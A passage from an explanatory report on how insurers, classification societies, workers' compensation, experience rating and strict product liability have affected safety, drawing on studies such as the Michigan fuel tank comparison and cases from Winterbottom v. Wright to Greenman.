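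The federal appeals court ruled for ABS in 2012. It found that none of this was evidence of recklessness, because a delay in improving a rule does not prove that the old rule was obviously dangerous. The judges left open whether a classification society owes any duty to a coastal state.

France sued ABS separately in Bordeaux in 2010 for €67.5 million in clean-up costs. ABS claimed the immunity of the Bahamas, the ship's flag state. The Cour de cassation rejected this defence, holding that immunity can protect a society's work for a flag state, but not the classification work that a shipowner pays for (CML CMI Database). In February 2025 the Bordeaux court ruled that France had sued too late, more than six years after the accident, and France has appealed (IOPC Funds (2025)).

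### Inspections in port

Port inspections provide a check on classification societies that does not depend on fees from shipowners. Government inspectors can board foreign ships and detain those they find unsafe. The Paris Memorandum, a group of mainly European maritime authorities, ranks societies by how often its inspectors detain ships for faults they attribute to the society. Such detentions follow well under 1% of inspections for the large IACS members, but some small societies have rates many times higher.

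These rankings suggest that societies differ in quality, but careful owners may prefer strict societies, while owners of poor ships look for lenient ones. Comparing the same ships before and after they changed society would help separate the two explanations. Detentions are still useful warnings. By 1997 the *Prestige* was on an internal ABS watch list of ships that port authorities had detained more than once.

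### Ships outside the system

Under sanctions on Russian oil, many tanker owners have done without the main insurers and classification societies. Tankers in the "shadow fleet" hide their ownership or cargo to evade restrictions, and many are old. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026), an opinion article, cites an estimate of about 1,000 such ships, or 15–20% of the world's tanker fleet.

The same article describes the *Caroline Bezengi*, a tanker built in 2001 that ran aground off Oman with 800,000 barrels of Russian crude. It puts the clean-up cost at $200 million to $500 million. The registered owner had already dissolved, and no insurer had come forward. An International Group club would have paid at least part of that bill if it had insured the ship, but it might have refused to insure it.

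Refusing a ship insurance or classification restrains an owner who needs mainstream charterers, lenders and ports. It does much less when buyers will accept oil from a ship without insurance or classification. Some owners also evade public control. A photo caption in Sharma's *Safety Oversight Must Not be Pushed Out of Sight* identifies one tanker seized by American forces as sanctioned, falsely flagged and out of class.

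In September 2026 a group of shipping nations issued its first statement in 60 years, which treated uninsured shadow fleets as a permanent feature of shipping (Rosanes 2026, *Shipping's two-tier system is now a structural risk, nations warn*). Governments can still make these ships harder to operate, and The Maritime Executive's *CREA* reports that Europe's increased detentions are having an effect. Officials and the industry are also discussing how some shadow tankers might return to ordinary trade (The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Industry Highlights Conditions to “Rehabilitate” Shadow Fleet*). To rejoin an IACS society, a ship classed elsewhere or not at all must first pass a specific class survey.

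## Workers' compensation and premiums that follow accident records

Early boiler and ship insurance mainly protected property and often paid nothing when an accident killed workers or sailors. Between 1911 and 1920, most American states adopted workers' compensation, which makes employers responsible for compensating injured workers regardless of who was at fault. Insurers adjust the premiums of all but the smallest employers according to their past claims, a practice called experience rating. The system therefore provides a large test of whether experience rating, and making employers pay for injuries more generally, prevents injuries.

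### The bargain

Before these laws, an injured worker had to prove that the employer had been negligent. The employer could still avoid paying by using one of three defences:

- **Assumption of risk:** the worker knew about the danger and accepted it by taking the job.
- **Fellow servant:** another worker caused the accident (the British doctrine of common employment).
- **Contributory negligence:** the injured worker's own carelessness helped cause the accident.

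A miner hurt by falling rock might lose his suit against his employer on three grounds: he knew that roofs fell, a workmate had set the prop badly, and he had kept loading coal beneath it.

According to the economic historian Fishback, about half the families of workers killed on the job received some payment, and those payments averaged about a year's income. Aldrich argues in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that American industry developed its methods with little regard for safety because accidents cost employers so little. From 1900 to 1904, about 3.5 of every thousand American soft-coal miners died at work each year, compared with 1.3 in Britain, although geology and mining methods also contributed to the difference.

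Workers' compensation made employers strictly liable for injuries arising from work, so they paid even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. In return, the worker accepted a limited sum and generally gave up the right to sue. Benefits were at most about two thirds of lost wages and started only after a waiting period of three days to two weeks. Under New Jersey's 1911 law, the family of a man killed at work who had earned the national average of $14.83 a week would receive $6.67 a week for nearly six years. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) values those payments at about two and a half years of his income.

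Fishback and Kantor estimate that employers' total payments for injuries rose by 75% to 200% under workers' compensation. Stonega, a Virginia coal company, spent about 97 cents per $100 of payroll on injured workers and their families before the state's law took effect in 1919, and about $1.70 afterward.

Employers generally had to buy insurance or show that they could pay claims themselves, which reduced the risk that injured workers would get nothing because their employer couldn't pay. Most states relied on private insurers. Some set up a public fund to compete with them, and seven, including Ohio and Washington, required employers to use the state's fund. Some of the first laws made participation optional, and many exempted farms, domestic service and very small firms.

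Employers, workers and insurers all had reasons to support workers' compensation laws. Employers disliked unpredictable jury awards and worried that legislatures would take away their legal defences. They also recovered much of the cost of compensation through lower wages. Fishback and Kantor compared wages across states and years as the laws took effect. In coal mining, hourly pay fell by about 1.7 cents for each extra cent of expected benefits, enough to cover the employer's whole insurance cost. In lumber it fell by about one cent, and in the unionised building trades it did not fall at all.

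Workers' compensation could benefit even workers who paid for it through lower wages, because they had struggled to buy accident insurance themselves. Insurers could not tell careful workers from careless ones, so adverse selection was a serious problem. Aetna limited some coal miners to $250 of accidental death cover, while a physician could buy $10,000. In states with higher accident benefits, working-class families kept less in savings, which suggests that they had been saving because they could not get enough insurance. Union leaders also hoped that workers' compensation would make workplaces safer. Samuel Gompers, who led the American Federation of Labor, had studied Germany's system and thought it made businesses more interested in safety.

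The laws created a large market for insurers, who sold one policy to an employer instead of trying to judge each worker. Insurers opposed state funds, which threatened to take that business away.

### How an employer's record changes its premium

Workers' compensation premiums start from a rate for each type of work. In an example from *ABCs of Experience Rating*, a guide by the National Council on Compensation Insurance, a roofing company pays $63.17 per $100 of roofers' wages but only 75 cents per $100 of clerks' wages. These rates affect how much roofing is done, because roofing companies have to cover the cost of roofers' injuries. They don't reward a careful roofing company, since its careless competitors pay the same rate.

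Experience rating adds that reward by multiplying the premium by a "modification", M:

M = (Ap + W × Ae + (1 − W) × Ee + B) / (E + B)

The terms are:

- **Ap**, actual primary losses, is the part of each claim below a "split point", which was $18,000 in most states in 2021.
- **Ae**, actual excess losses, is the part above the split point, up to a limit for each accident.
- **E**, expected losses, is what an average employer with the same payroll and types of work would have over the same period, usually three years.
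- **Ee** is the part of E expected to fall above the split point.
- **W** is the weight given to the employer's own excess losses. It is between 0 and 1 and rises with the employer's size.
- **B**, the ballast, is a fixed amount that keeps M close to 1.

Suppose an employer has expected losses of $100,000, of which $60,000 is excess. Its actual losses are $60,000 primary and $90,000 excess, W is 0.2 and B is $20,000. Then:

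M = (60,000 + 18,000 + 48,000 + 20,000) / 120,000 ≈ 1.22

The employer's losses were 50% higher than expected, but its premium rises by only 22%, or about $10,800 on an annual premium of $50,000.

Primary losses count in full because frequent accidents predict future costs better than one expensive accident, whose severity depends partly on luck. Ten injuries costing $5,000 each would give the same employer an M of 0.98, while a single $50,000 injury would give 0.77.

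Inflation can upset this balance. The split point stayed at $5,000 while the average claim more than doubled, so a growing share of losses fell into the lightly weighted excess part. *The Recent Review and Changes to the National Council on Compensation Insurance's … Plan* (Evans 2021) describes how NCCI then raised the split point to $15,000 plus inflation over three years. According to Gallagher's *Upcoming Workers Compensation Updates*, NCCI began introducing a new method in 36 states in November 2023 and planned to give each state a separate split point.

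### Why small firms have less to gain

The smallest employers do not qualify for experience rating, so their M is always 1. In NCCI's example, an employer qualifies with $12,000 of premium over two years, or an average of $6,000 a year over the whole period. About 740,000 employers qualified in 2019, according to NCCI's *Basics of Experience Rating* (2020).

Small employers that do qualify gain little from a good record. The table compares the employer above with one a tenth of its size. The small employer's W and B are invented, but both are lower than the larger employer's, as they would be under NCCI's plan.

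| | Larger employer | Small employer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses over three years | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Yearly premium when M is 1 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| W | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| B | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| M after three years without a claim | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Yearly saving from a clean record | $21,700 | $860 |

If the small employer could prevent all its injuries for $2,000 a year, its insurer would save an average of $3,300 a year in claims. But the employer's premium would fall by only $860, about a quarter of the insurer's saving, so experience rating alone would not make the precaution worthwhile. The larger employer would save $21,700 in premiums by preventing injuries that cost its insurer $33,300 a year, or about two thirds of the insurer's saving.

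There is a good statistical reason not to tie a small employer's premium closely to its accident record. Where accidents are rare, a clean record is often just luck, and one serious injury can cost many times the annual premium, so premiums that closely followed the record would swing wildly.

The reward also comes late. NCCI's calculation for a policy starting in January 2021 used claims from policies that began in 2017, 2018 and 2019. An employer that installed machine guards in January 2020 would see no effect on its modification until 2022, and the full effect only in 2024. A three-year record is even less useful for diseases that take decades to appear.

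Evans reports a test of how well the formula predicts losses. NCCI sorted employers into five groups by their modifications and looked at their later claims. Those with higher modifications had higher losses relative to their unadjusted premiums, and adjusting the premiums removed most of the difference. Insurers can therefore price risks more accurately using past claims, but the test does not show that the surcharge makes employers more careful.

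### The "Safety First" movement

After the compensation laws passed, large companies began to treat safety as part of management, in what became known as the "Safety First" movement. They put guards on machines, set up safety departments run by engineers and formed committees of managers and workers. Machine makers developed safer designs. In 1913 companies founded the National Safety Council to share information. According to Aldrich, the movement began because compensation and stricter liability laws sharply raised the cost of accidents.

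Insurers used inspection as well as experience rating. Private insurers and state funds inspected coal mines or reviewed their accident records, and charged safer mines less. The inspectors compared each mine with an "ideal" one, much as fire insurers used schedules to compare a building with a standard one. Mining companies responded with first-aid teams and safety training, and safety became more prominent in Stonega's reports after 1919.

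In steel, injuries fell from 44.1 per million hours worked in 1910–1913 to 11.7 in 1937–1939, and deaths fell by about two thirds. Injuries across all manufacturing fell by 38% between 1926 and 1939. Aldrich also credits lower labour turnover, since new workers are more likely to get hurt, and electrification, which improved lighting and removed dangerous belts and shafts. Small firms made less progress, which he attributes to premiums that barely varied with their accident rates. That fits the argument for experience rating, but small firms also had less money for safety engineers.

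Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with a leading role in a 50% fall in injury rates between 1926 and 1945. Aldrich's figures for manufacturing show a fall of only 23% over the same period, from 24.2 to 18.6 injuries per million hours, because injuries rose again during the Second World War. Trout may be using a different series, but neither figure separates the effect of the insurers' work from the effects of the other changes.

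### Deaths under the new laws

States adopted workers' compensation at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with those without one yet. Fishback and Kantor review several such studies, all of which use data on deaths because employers could not easily hide them.

Chelius studied deaths from machinery accidents, excluding motor vehicles, in 26 states from 1900 to 1940. The figures came from standard death certificates, and about 87% of these deaths happened in workplaces. After allowing for state safety regulations, he found that compensation laws reduced the death rate relative to the national average. His measure of exposure was crude because he divided deaths by the whole labour force rather than by the number of people working near machines. Buffum later reanalysed the data with more control variables. Some of his estimates matched Chelius's, but others were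 smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Fishback compared death rates in coal mining across 23 coal-producing states from 1903 to 1930, allowing for mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines and strikes. Workers' compensation laws were associated with a 28% increase in the death rate. Laws that only weakened employers' defences in court were associated with a 20% increase, equivalent to one extra death for every 965 men working a normal year. In a slightly different sample, Buffum found increases of 19% for compensation laws and 25% for laws that only weakened employers' defences.

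Fishback and Kantor attribute the rise to moral hazard among miners. Most were paid by the ton, so a miner could earn more by loading another car before propping up the roof. If the roof then injured him, he would probably have received nothing under the old rules, but he would receive compensation under the new ones. Compensation could encourage miners to take small risks with their lives because only one accident in every 50 to 100 was fatal, so they would not have expected to die.

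Mine owners had a stronger reason to prevent accidents than before, but prevention was expensive. A mine supervisor might need a whole day to visit 60 men in separate rooms, while a factory foreman could see the same number in two hours. Factories could also install guards that protected workers constantly. These differences account for the opposite results in coal and manufacturing, although better reporting of mine deaths remains a possible explanation.

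An earlier version of Fishback's coal study found increases of 20% to 23% in states with public insurance funds, but a smaller, statistically insignificant increase in states that relied entirely on private insurers. Private insurers may have controlled moral hazard better. But states chose their own systems, so other differences between the states could explain this result.

Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, used a 1982 household survey and new federal data on workplace deaths to estimate that death rates would rise by more than 20% without workers' compensation. This suggests that employers' safety efforts now outweigh any extra risks workers take. However, compensation laws had existed in every state for decades by then, so the estimate relies on differences in benefits to predict what would happen without any.

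### Fewer injuries and fewer claims

Non-fatal injuries are harder to study because the laws also changed how often people reported them. Reports rose enormously when compensation began, since workers could now get paid for their injuries. When Buffum used deaths reported by state agencies instead of death certificates, compensation also appeared to increase deaths, but Fishback and Kantor attribute this largely to better reporting. Most modern studies find that higher benefits lead to more recorded non-fatal injuries, but some of these may be injuries that workers exaggerated or would otherwise not have reported.

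Experience rating creates the opposite problem, because it rewards employers for having fewer claims whether or not they have fewer injuries. For the larger employer above, each extra dollar of primary losses adds about 42 cents to the yearly premium for three years, or about $1.25 in total. If a worker needed $2,000 of medical treatment but lost little or no time from work, the claim would raise the employer's premiums by about $2,500. The employer would save about $500 by paying the doctor itself and not telling the insurer.

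NCCI's plan partly addresses this problem by excluding 70% of any claim that involves only medical costs. The $2,000 claim then adds just $750 to premiums, so the employer has a reason to report it. Claims that include lost wages still count in full. An employer can therefore gain by pressing an injured worker not to claim, or by finding the worker a desk job before wage benefits begin, so that the claim stays "medical only". An early return can be good for the worker, but it does not mean the workplace has become safer.

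National figures are also ambiguous. Fishback reports that recorded injuries and illnesses per 100 private-sector workers fell by 32% after 1972, while cases involving lost workdays stayed roughly constant. Employers may have prevented mainly minor injuries, or fewer people may have reported them. Higher benefits could also have kept the number of lost-workday cases up by encouraging longer absences.

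A good test of experience rating would compare employers just above the premium threshold with those just below it, using hospital records as well as insurance claims. If claims fell but hospital visits for work injuries did not, the premiums would be changing what employers report rather than how many workers get hurt.

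## When insurers reduce risk and when they do not

Ben-Shahar and Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* argues that insurers can use tools such as experience rating to regulate safety better than government does. Critics reply that insurance itself weakens people's incentive to be careful, and that insurers mostly offset this effect.

### Insurers as regulators

An insurer's influence begins before it sells a policy. It asks about the applicant's precautions, may inspect the site, and then sets a price or refuses cover. The policy may require particular precautions, and a deductible makes the policyholder pay the first part of any loss. After a loss, the insurer can refuse to pay if the policyholder broke the terms or lied on the application. Insurers often investigate an application closely only if the customer later makes a claim, which is much cheaper than checking everyone and still gives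 applicants a reason to tell the truth.

Insurers also cooperate on safety. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Ben-Shahar and Logue's condensed article for the Cato Institute gives the example of LoJack, a transmitter that makes a stolen car much easier to recover. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, which benefits an insurer that covers many cars but not the buyer. Insurers often give a 20% discount for fitting one.

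Policyholders know which precautions they have taken, but they often don't know how much each one helps. Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, suggest that people who already want to avoid claims might take more care with insurance than without it, because discounts show them which precautions work.

### The objection, and a test for it

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who named this claim the "regulation thesis", think it is exaggerated. In their view, inspections and discounts usually only limit the moral hazard that insurance creates. They don't count a deductible as a tool of insurance, because the policyholder has no cover for that part of the loss. Trout, who reviews the dispute in detail, thinks this goes too far because even a small deductible can change behaviour considerably.

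Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that competition discourages insurers from investing in prevention. Suppose an insurer spends $3,000 on training that cuts a client's expected claims from $10,000 to $8,000 a year. If the client stays for five years at the old premium, the insurer saves $10,000. But a rival that spent nothing on training can offer cover for $8,000 the following year. The first insurer must then match that price or lose the client, so it recovers only $2,000 of the $3,000 it spent. The client could pay for the training itself, but only if it knew the training worked.

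Trout's test, whether there is less harm with insurance than with none, would settle the dispute. The answer depends partly on how careful the policyholder would be without it. Take the earlier example of a plant where a $4,000 precaution halves a 2% yearly chance of a $500,000 accident. Its expected harm each year under strict liability would be:

| | No insurance | Full cover, insurer cannot check care | Full cover, insurer checks care |
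|---|---|---|---|
| Owner can pay $500,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Owner can pay only $100,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

For the rich owner, even a perfect inspector only restores the level of care the owner would have taken without insurance, as Abraham and Schwarcz say. The poorer owner can lose at most $100,000, so the precaution is worth only $1,000 to that owner, who would not take it without insurance. A policy that offers a discount for taking the precaution, and verifies that it has been taken, therefore makes the plant safer than it would be without insurance. Trout calls this a "net regulatory effect". But the poorer owner would not choose to buy the policy, because full cover with the precaution costs $9,000 a year, while the owner's expected loss with neither insurance nor the precaution is only $2,000, so the law would have to require insurance.

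### Where insurance could improve on liability

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI systems, although the company did not fund the research. The article argues that insurance can reduce harm only where something already makes firms too careless, and that a shortage of assets is just one possible cause. Managers who expect to leave within a few years may neglect a disaster that will probably happen after they have gone. Some are overconfident, and others expect the government to rescue them. Competing firms may also spend too little on safety research because rivals can copy the results.

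An insurer can counter some of this by charging the firm a premium now for the risk of a remote disaster. Trout expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that injure outsiders. Insurers have less to add when the likely victims are customers, who already have a reason to avoid dangerous products.

Insurers don't always take these opportunities. Sending an engineer to inspect one large factory makes more sense than sending engineers to a thousand small shops, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. If claims take decades to arrive, the careless firm may no longer exist when its insurer pays. Past losses are also a poor guide to future ones when the technology is changing quickly.

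Some risks depend on what people outside the policy do. A kidnapper, for example, may choose a victim because an insurer will pay the ransom. *Third Party Moral Hazard* (2019) argues that deductibles and compulsory precautions are poorly suited to this problem because they influence the policyholder rather than the outsider.

An insurer with few competitors is less likely to have its customers poached, so it keeps more of what it saves through prevention. Trout cites studies in which monopoly insurers invested more in reducing losses. But a monopoly can also overcharge, so safer policyholders would not necessarily pay less.

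### Fuel tanks in Michigan and Illinois

Some of the best evidence on premiums that vary with risk comes from underground tanks at gas stations. Bare steel tanks corrode and leak fuel into groundwater. Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to have $1 million of cover per leak, from either a private insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana had nearly identical funds, which charged all owners the same small fee, regardless of the age or condition of their tanks, and raised the rest of their money from a fuel tax.

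By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference to compare leaks in the three states.

Private premiums varied widely with the risk. One insurer charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 a year in premiums by replacing them. Replacing them a year early would cost that owner an estimated $2,700 or so, mostly in interest. A privately insured owner would therefore save money by replacing the tanks early, while an owner in a state fund would do better to wait.

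| Sites with a leak each year, per 100 | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

These figures include sites that had closed. Michigan's leak rate fell further than Illinois's by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites, or 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years, this comes to roughly 3,200 fewer leaks. Michigan therefore avoided about $400 million in clean-up costs, at an average of $125,000 per leak.

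About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. The other half came from stations that closed. Stations closed at almost the same rate in both states, but Michigan's owners shut the most leak-prone ones sooner.

The study's main weakness is that only one state changed its system. Michigan's long-running stations also started with nearly twice as many tanks over 20 years old per site as those in Illinois, so a 1998 federal deadline for corrosion protection on old tanks might have helped Michigan more even if it had kept its old system. But the gap between the two states narrowed in 1996, soon after the switch to private insurance and two years before the deadline.

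Concealment probably explains little of the result. Owners with private insurance also had a reason to hide leaks, since one insurer raised premiums by 10% to 20% after a leak. But they risked a fine of $11,000 a day if they failed to report one, and state rules required an inspection for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank.

The fuel tank study shows that private insurance with risk-based premiums worked better than a fund with a flat fee, a result Abraham and Schwarcz could accept. Trout cites it as evidence that insurance reduces harm, but owners had cover under both systems, so the study did not compare insurance with no insurance. Stations with no cover might still have done worse than those with private insurance, because a serious leak could cost more than a small station would ever earn. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther,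 2011) makes a similar point about fines, which small firms can escape through bankruptcy.

### Drivers who agree to monitoring

Car insurers can record how their customers drive. In Jin and Vasserman's study of American drivers, insurers offered possible discounts to people who accepted monitoring. Trout reports that safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and that those who did became 30% safer still.

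Comparing monitored drivers with unmonitored ones can overstate how much monitoring reduces accidents, because the drivers who volunteer may already be safer. Suppose drivers who decline monitoring have 10 accidents per thousand, while those who volunteer had 8 before monitoring began. If monitoring reduces the volunteers' accidents by 30%, their rate falls to 5.6. An insurer that compared the two groups would find 44% fewer accidents among monitored drivers, which is more than the 30% reduction because it includes the difference that existed beforehand.

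The 30% improvement shows that insurers can change behaviour when they can observe it, but not that monitored drivers are safer than they would be without insurance. Cohen and Dehejia found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful, so monitoring may partly restore care that insurance had removed.

### Fewer claims without less harm

A liability insurer loses money when an injured person makes a successful claim. It can avoid that loss by preventing the injury or by making the claim less likely to succeed. Suppose an employer's insurer expects to pay $100,000 a year for discrimination claims and has $10,000 to spend on reducing that amount. Fairer promotion procedures would save $20,000 by preventing some discrimination. The insurer would gain more from better paperwork, which would save $40,000 because more claims would fail in court, but would not prevent any discrimination.

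Talesh found a similar preference in employment practices insurance, which covers employers against claims by their workers. Trout reports that the insurers mainly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits and did less to promote fair treatment at work. Baker and Griffith studied directors' and officers' insurance, which covers company leaders when shareholders sue them, and found that insurers often failed to take steps that could have limited misconduct. According to Baker and Swedloff, Baker and Griffith later concluded that this insurance leaves shareholders with the cost of managers' poor incentives.

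These findings cover insurers' behavior and don't measure whether discrimination or fraud increased. An employer might also avoid lawsuits by treating workers better. Still, the findings are a serious problem for the regulation thesis, because a drop in an insurer's claims costs is not evidence that harm has fallen.

Liability insurers' policies typically let them run the legal defence and decide when to settle, so they already have the lawyers and experience to defend claims. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who keep damaging findings about their clients hidden.

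Records and legal arguments help a firm most under negligence, where they can show that it took reasonable care. Insurers may also resist a new safety device if its adoption would lead courts to expect every policyholder to have it. Under strict liability, a firm cannot avoid liability by showing that it took care, so preventing accidents is a better investment. The parties can still dispute who caused the harm and how much compensation is due.

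Liability insurers can sometimes avoid paying by defeating an injured stranger's claim in court, but property insurers don't have that opportunity. If a covered mill burns down by accident, its fire insurer normally has to pay. This may be one reason the clearest successes so far, such as the factory mutuals' sprinklers, involved the policyholder's own property. But those insurers had less reason to care about losses to uninsured neighbours.

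### Mutuals, specialists and nuclear power

Even sceptics accept that specialist insurers can reduce losses, and most of the best-known successes involve mutuals. In the training example, a rival could capture the $2,000 saving from training that another insurer had paid for. In a mutual, the savings return to the firms that paid for them. Members also usually work in the same industry, so they can more easily recognise carelessness and put pressure on each other.

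American nuclear operators formed such a system after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They realised that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and shares good practice. They also created a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). An operator has to belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections affect the premium.

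INPO relies mainly on peer pressure, but it has had help from the government. It once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. The commission can revoke an operator's licence, and the industry also knows that poor performance could lead to stricter rules.

Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation and contrasts NEIL with American Nuclear Insurers, a stock company that already covered operators' liability before the Three Mile Island accident. American Nuclear Insurers is also a specialist that employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on the results, yet the accident still happened.

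The comparison is suggestive, but the accident itself gave every operator a new reason to be careful, regardless of who insured its plants. Operators had shared some of the risk since 1975, when Congress required them all to contribute if a major accident happened at any plant, but they did not form an effective mutual until after an accident. Seeing what one accident did to the whole industry apparently did more to bring them together than the distant prospect of having to pay after a disaster.

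A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to reveal damaging information about both companies. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly before more came out.

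## From fault to strict liability in product and hazardous-activity law

An insurer can defeat a claim by proving that its client took reasonable care, but only where liability depends on carelessness. In the 1840s, someone hurt by a badly made product often could not sue the maker, even with proof of carelessness. Over the next 120 years, courts allowed these victims to sue careless makers, and American courts then largely stopped requiring proof of carelessness. Hazardous activities such as blasting come under a separate rule, which began with a case about a flooded coal mine.

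### Suing a maker who sold to someone else

In August 1840 a mail coach broke down on its way to Holyhead, in Wales, and the fall lamed its driver, Winterbottom, for life. A contractor named Wright had agreed with the Postmaster General to supply the coach and keep it in repair, but the driver worked for other contractors. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), the Court of Exchequer in London held that Wright's duty came only from his contract, so the driver could not sue him. Lawyers call the contractual relationship that the two men lacked "privity of contract".

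The judges reached this result even assuming that Wright had been careless. Lord Abinger feared that if the driver could sue, so could every passenger and even people walking along the road. Baron Alderson thought that once courts went one step beyond the parties to the contract, there was "no reason why we should not go fifty".

New York's highest court made an exception ten years later. Mary Ann Thomas's doctor had prescribed extract of dandelion, a harmless medicine, but her jar contained belladonna, a deadly poison. Winchester's business had mislabelled the jar, which then passed through two druggists before her husband bought it. In *Thomas v Winchester* (1852), the court held Winchester liable because a mislabelled poison put human life in imminent danger. The druggists were not going to take the medicine themselves, so a duty owed only to them would have protected nobody. But the court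 still thought the builder of a defective wagon owed no duty to a person who hired it from a later owner.

The court did not extend this exception to boilers. In *Losee v. Clute* (1873), a boiler exploded at a paper mill and damaged a neighbour's property. The neighbour could not recover from the boiler's makers, partly because the mill had done its own test of the boiler.

The court widened the exception in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916). Donald MacPherson was driving a Buick he had bought from a dealer when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and a reasonable inspection could have revealed the weak wood. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer must take care if its product is reasonably certain to endanger life when badly made and it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without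 testing it. Buick admitted owing a duty only to the dealer, but Cardozo pointed out that the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car.

MacPherson still had to prove negligence, and Buick could cite its supplier's record. According to the dissenting judge, Buick had bought 80,000 wheels from that supplier, and none had proved defective before. Goldberg and Zipursky, in *The Myths of MacPherson*, reject the common view that the ruling was an early form of strict liability. The ruling also changed the law gradually. Van Detta (2026), in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, finds that New York's lower appeal courts often held back the change.

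Britain followed in 1932 with *Donoghue v. Stevenson*. May Donoghue's friend bought her a ginger beer at a café in Paisley, Scotland. Donoghue said she had drunk some of it before a decomposed snail floated out of the dark glass bottle. She had no contract with anyone, since her friend had paid. The House of Lords ruled three to two that the manufacturer owed her a duty of care, because it had sealed the bottle in a way that prevented anyone from inspecting the drink first. Lord Atkin based this on a general principle that people must take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbours", meaning anyone they should foresee their actions closely and directly affecting. Lord Buckmaster, dissenting, endorsed an earlier judge's warning that manufacturers would face claims they could not possibly investigate.

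### Liability without proof of carelessness

Investigating an accident is usually harder for the victim than for the manufacturer. Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting Coca-Cola bottles in a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand and cut it badly. Another employee threw away the pieces, and she could not show what the bottling company had done wrong. Workers' compensation paid her $42.60, which did not cover her medical costs and lost wages, according to Geistfeld's essay *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*. A jury ordered the bottler to pay her $2,900.

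In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), the Supreme Court of California upheld an award against the bottler by inferring negligence from a bottle's explosion. The court reasoned that a sound, properly filled bottle does not normally explode when handled carefully. The glass manufacturer tested about one new bottle in every 600 at 450 pounds per square inch, roughly nine times the normal pressure, but the bottler refilled used bottles without repeating that test.

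Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the court was imposing strict liability while calling it negligence. A waitress who knew nothing about bottling could hardly refute good evidence of the bottler's precautions. He would have made manufacturers liable for any defect that injured someone in normal use, whether or not they had been careless. He reasoned that manufacturers could do more than the public to prevent defects, and could insure against the remaining injuries and spread the cost across all their customers.

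Other courts reached a similar result through warranty, the seller's promise about the quality of the goods. In May 1955 Claus Henningsen bought a Plymouth for his wife, Helen. Ten days after they collected it, she was driving when something cracked under the hood, the steering wheel spun in her hands and the car hit a brick wall. The crash destroyed the evidence of what had failed, so the trial judge dismissed her negligence claim.

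In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc* (1960), the car's manufacturer, Chrysler, relied on a warranty in fine print on the back of the order form. Chrysler promised only to replace defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles, if the owner paid to send them to the factory, and disclaimed all other liability. The Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a new car carries an implied warranty that it is fit to drive, and that buyers can enforce it against the manufacturer even without a direct contract (privity). The court also struck down the disclaimer as contrary to public policy and extended the implied warranty to the buyer's family, as Odgers explains in *Sales*.

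Warranty law was designed for merchants, and some of its rules made little sense for injured consumers. William Greenman was using a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, when a piece of wood flew out and hit his forehead. He notified the manufacturer ten and a half months later, which it argued was too late for a warranty claim. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (1963), Traynor, now writing for a unanimous court, held that the notice rule did not apply and that manufacturers were strictly liable for defective products under the law of torts (civil wrongs), whatever the sales contract said. A year later, in *Vandermark v. Ford*, the Supreme Court of California applied this to defects "regardless of their source". Under that rule, Buick could not have escaped liability by blaming its wheel supplier.

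The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote a similar rule into section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts in 1965. Restatements do not bind courts, but most states adopted this section. Under it, a business that sells a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" is liable even if it "has exercised all possible care". A comment in the Restatement, reproduced in InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*, illustrates the difference between danger and defect with the example of whiskey, which is not defective merely because it makes people drunk but is defective if it is contaminated with a dangerous amount of fusel oil.

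### Three kinds of defect

Section 402A did not explain how to recognise a defect in a more complicated product. The Institute's Third Restatement, published in 1998, divides defects into three kinds.

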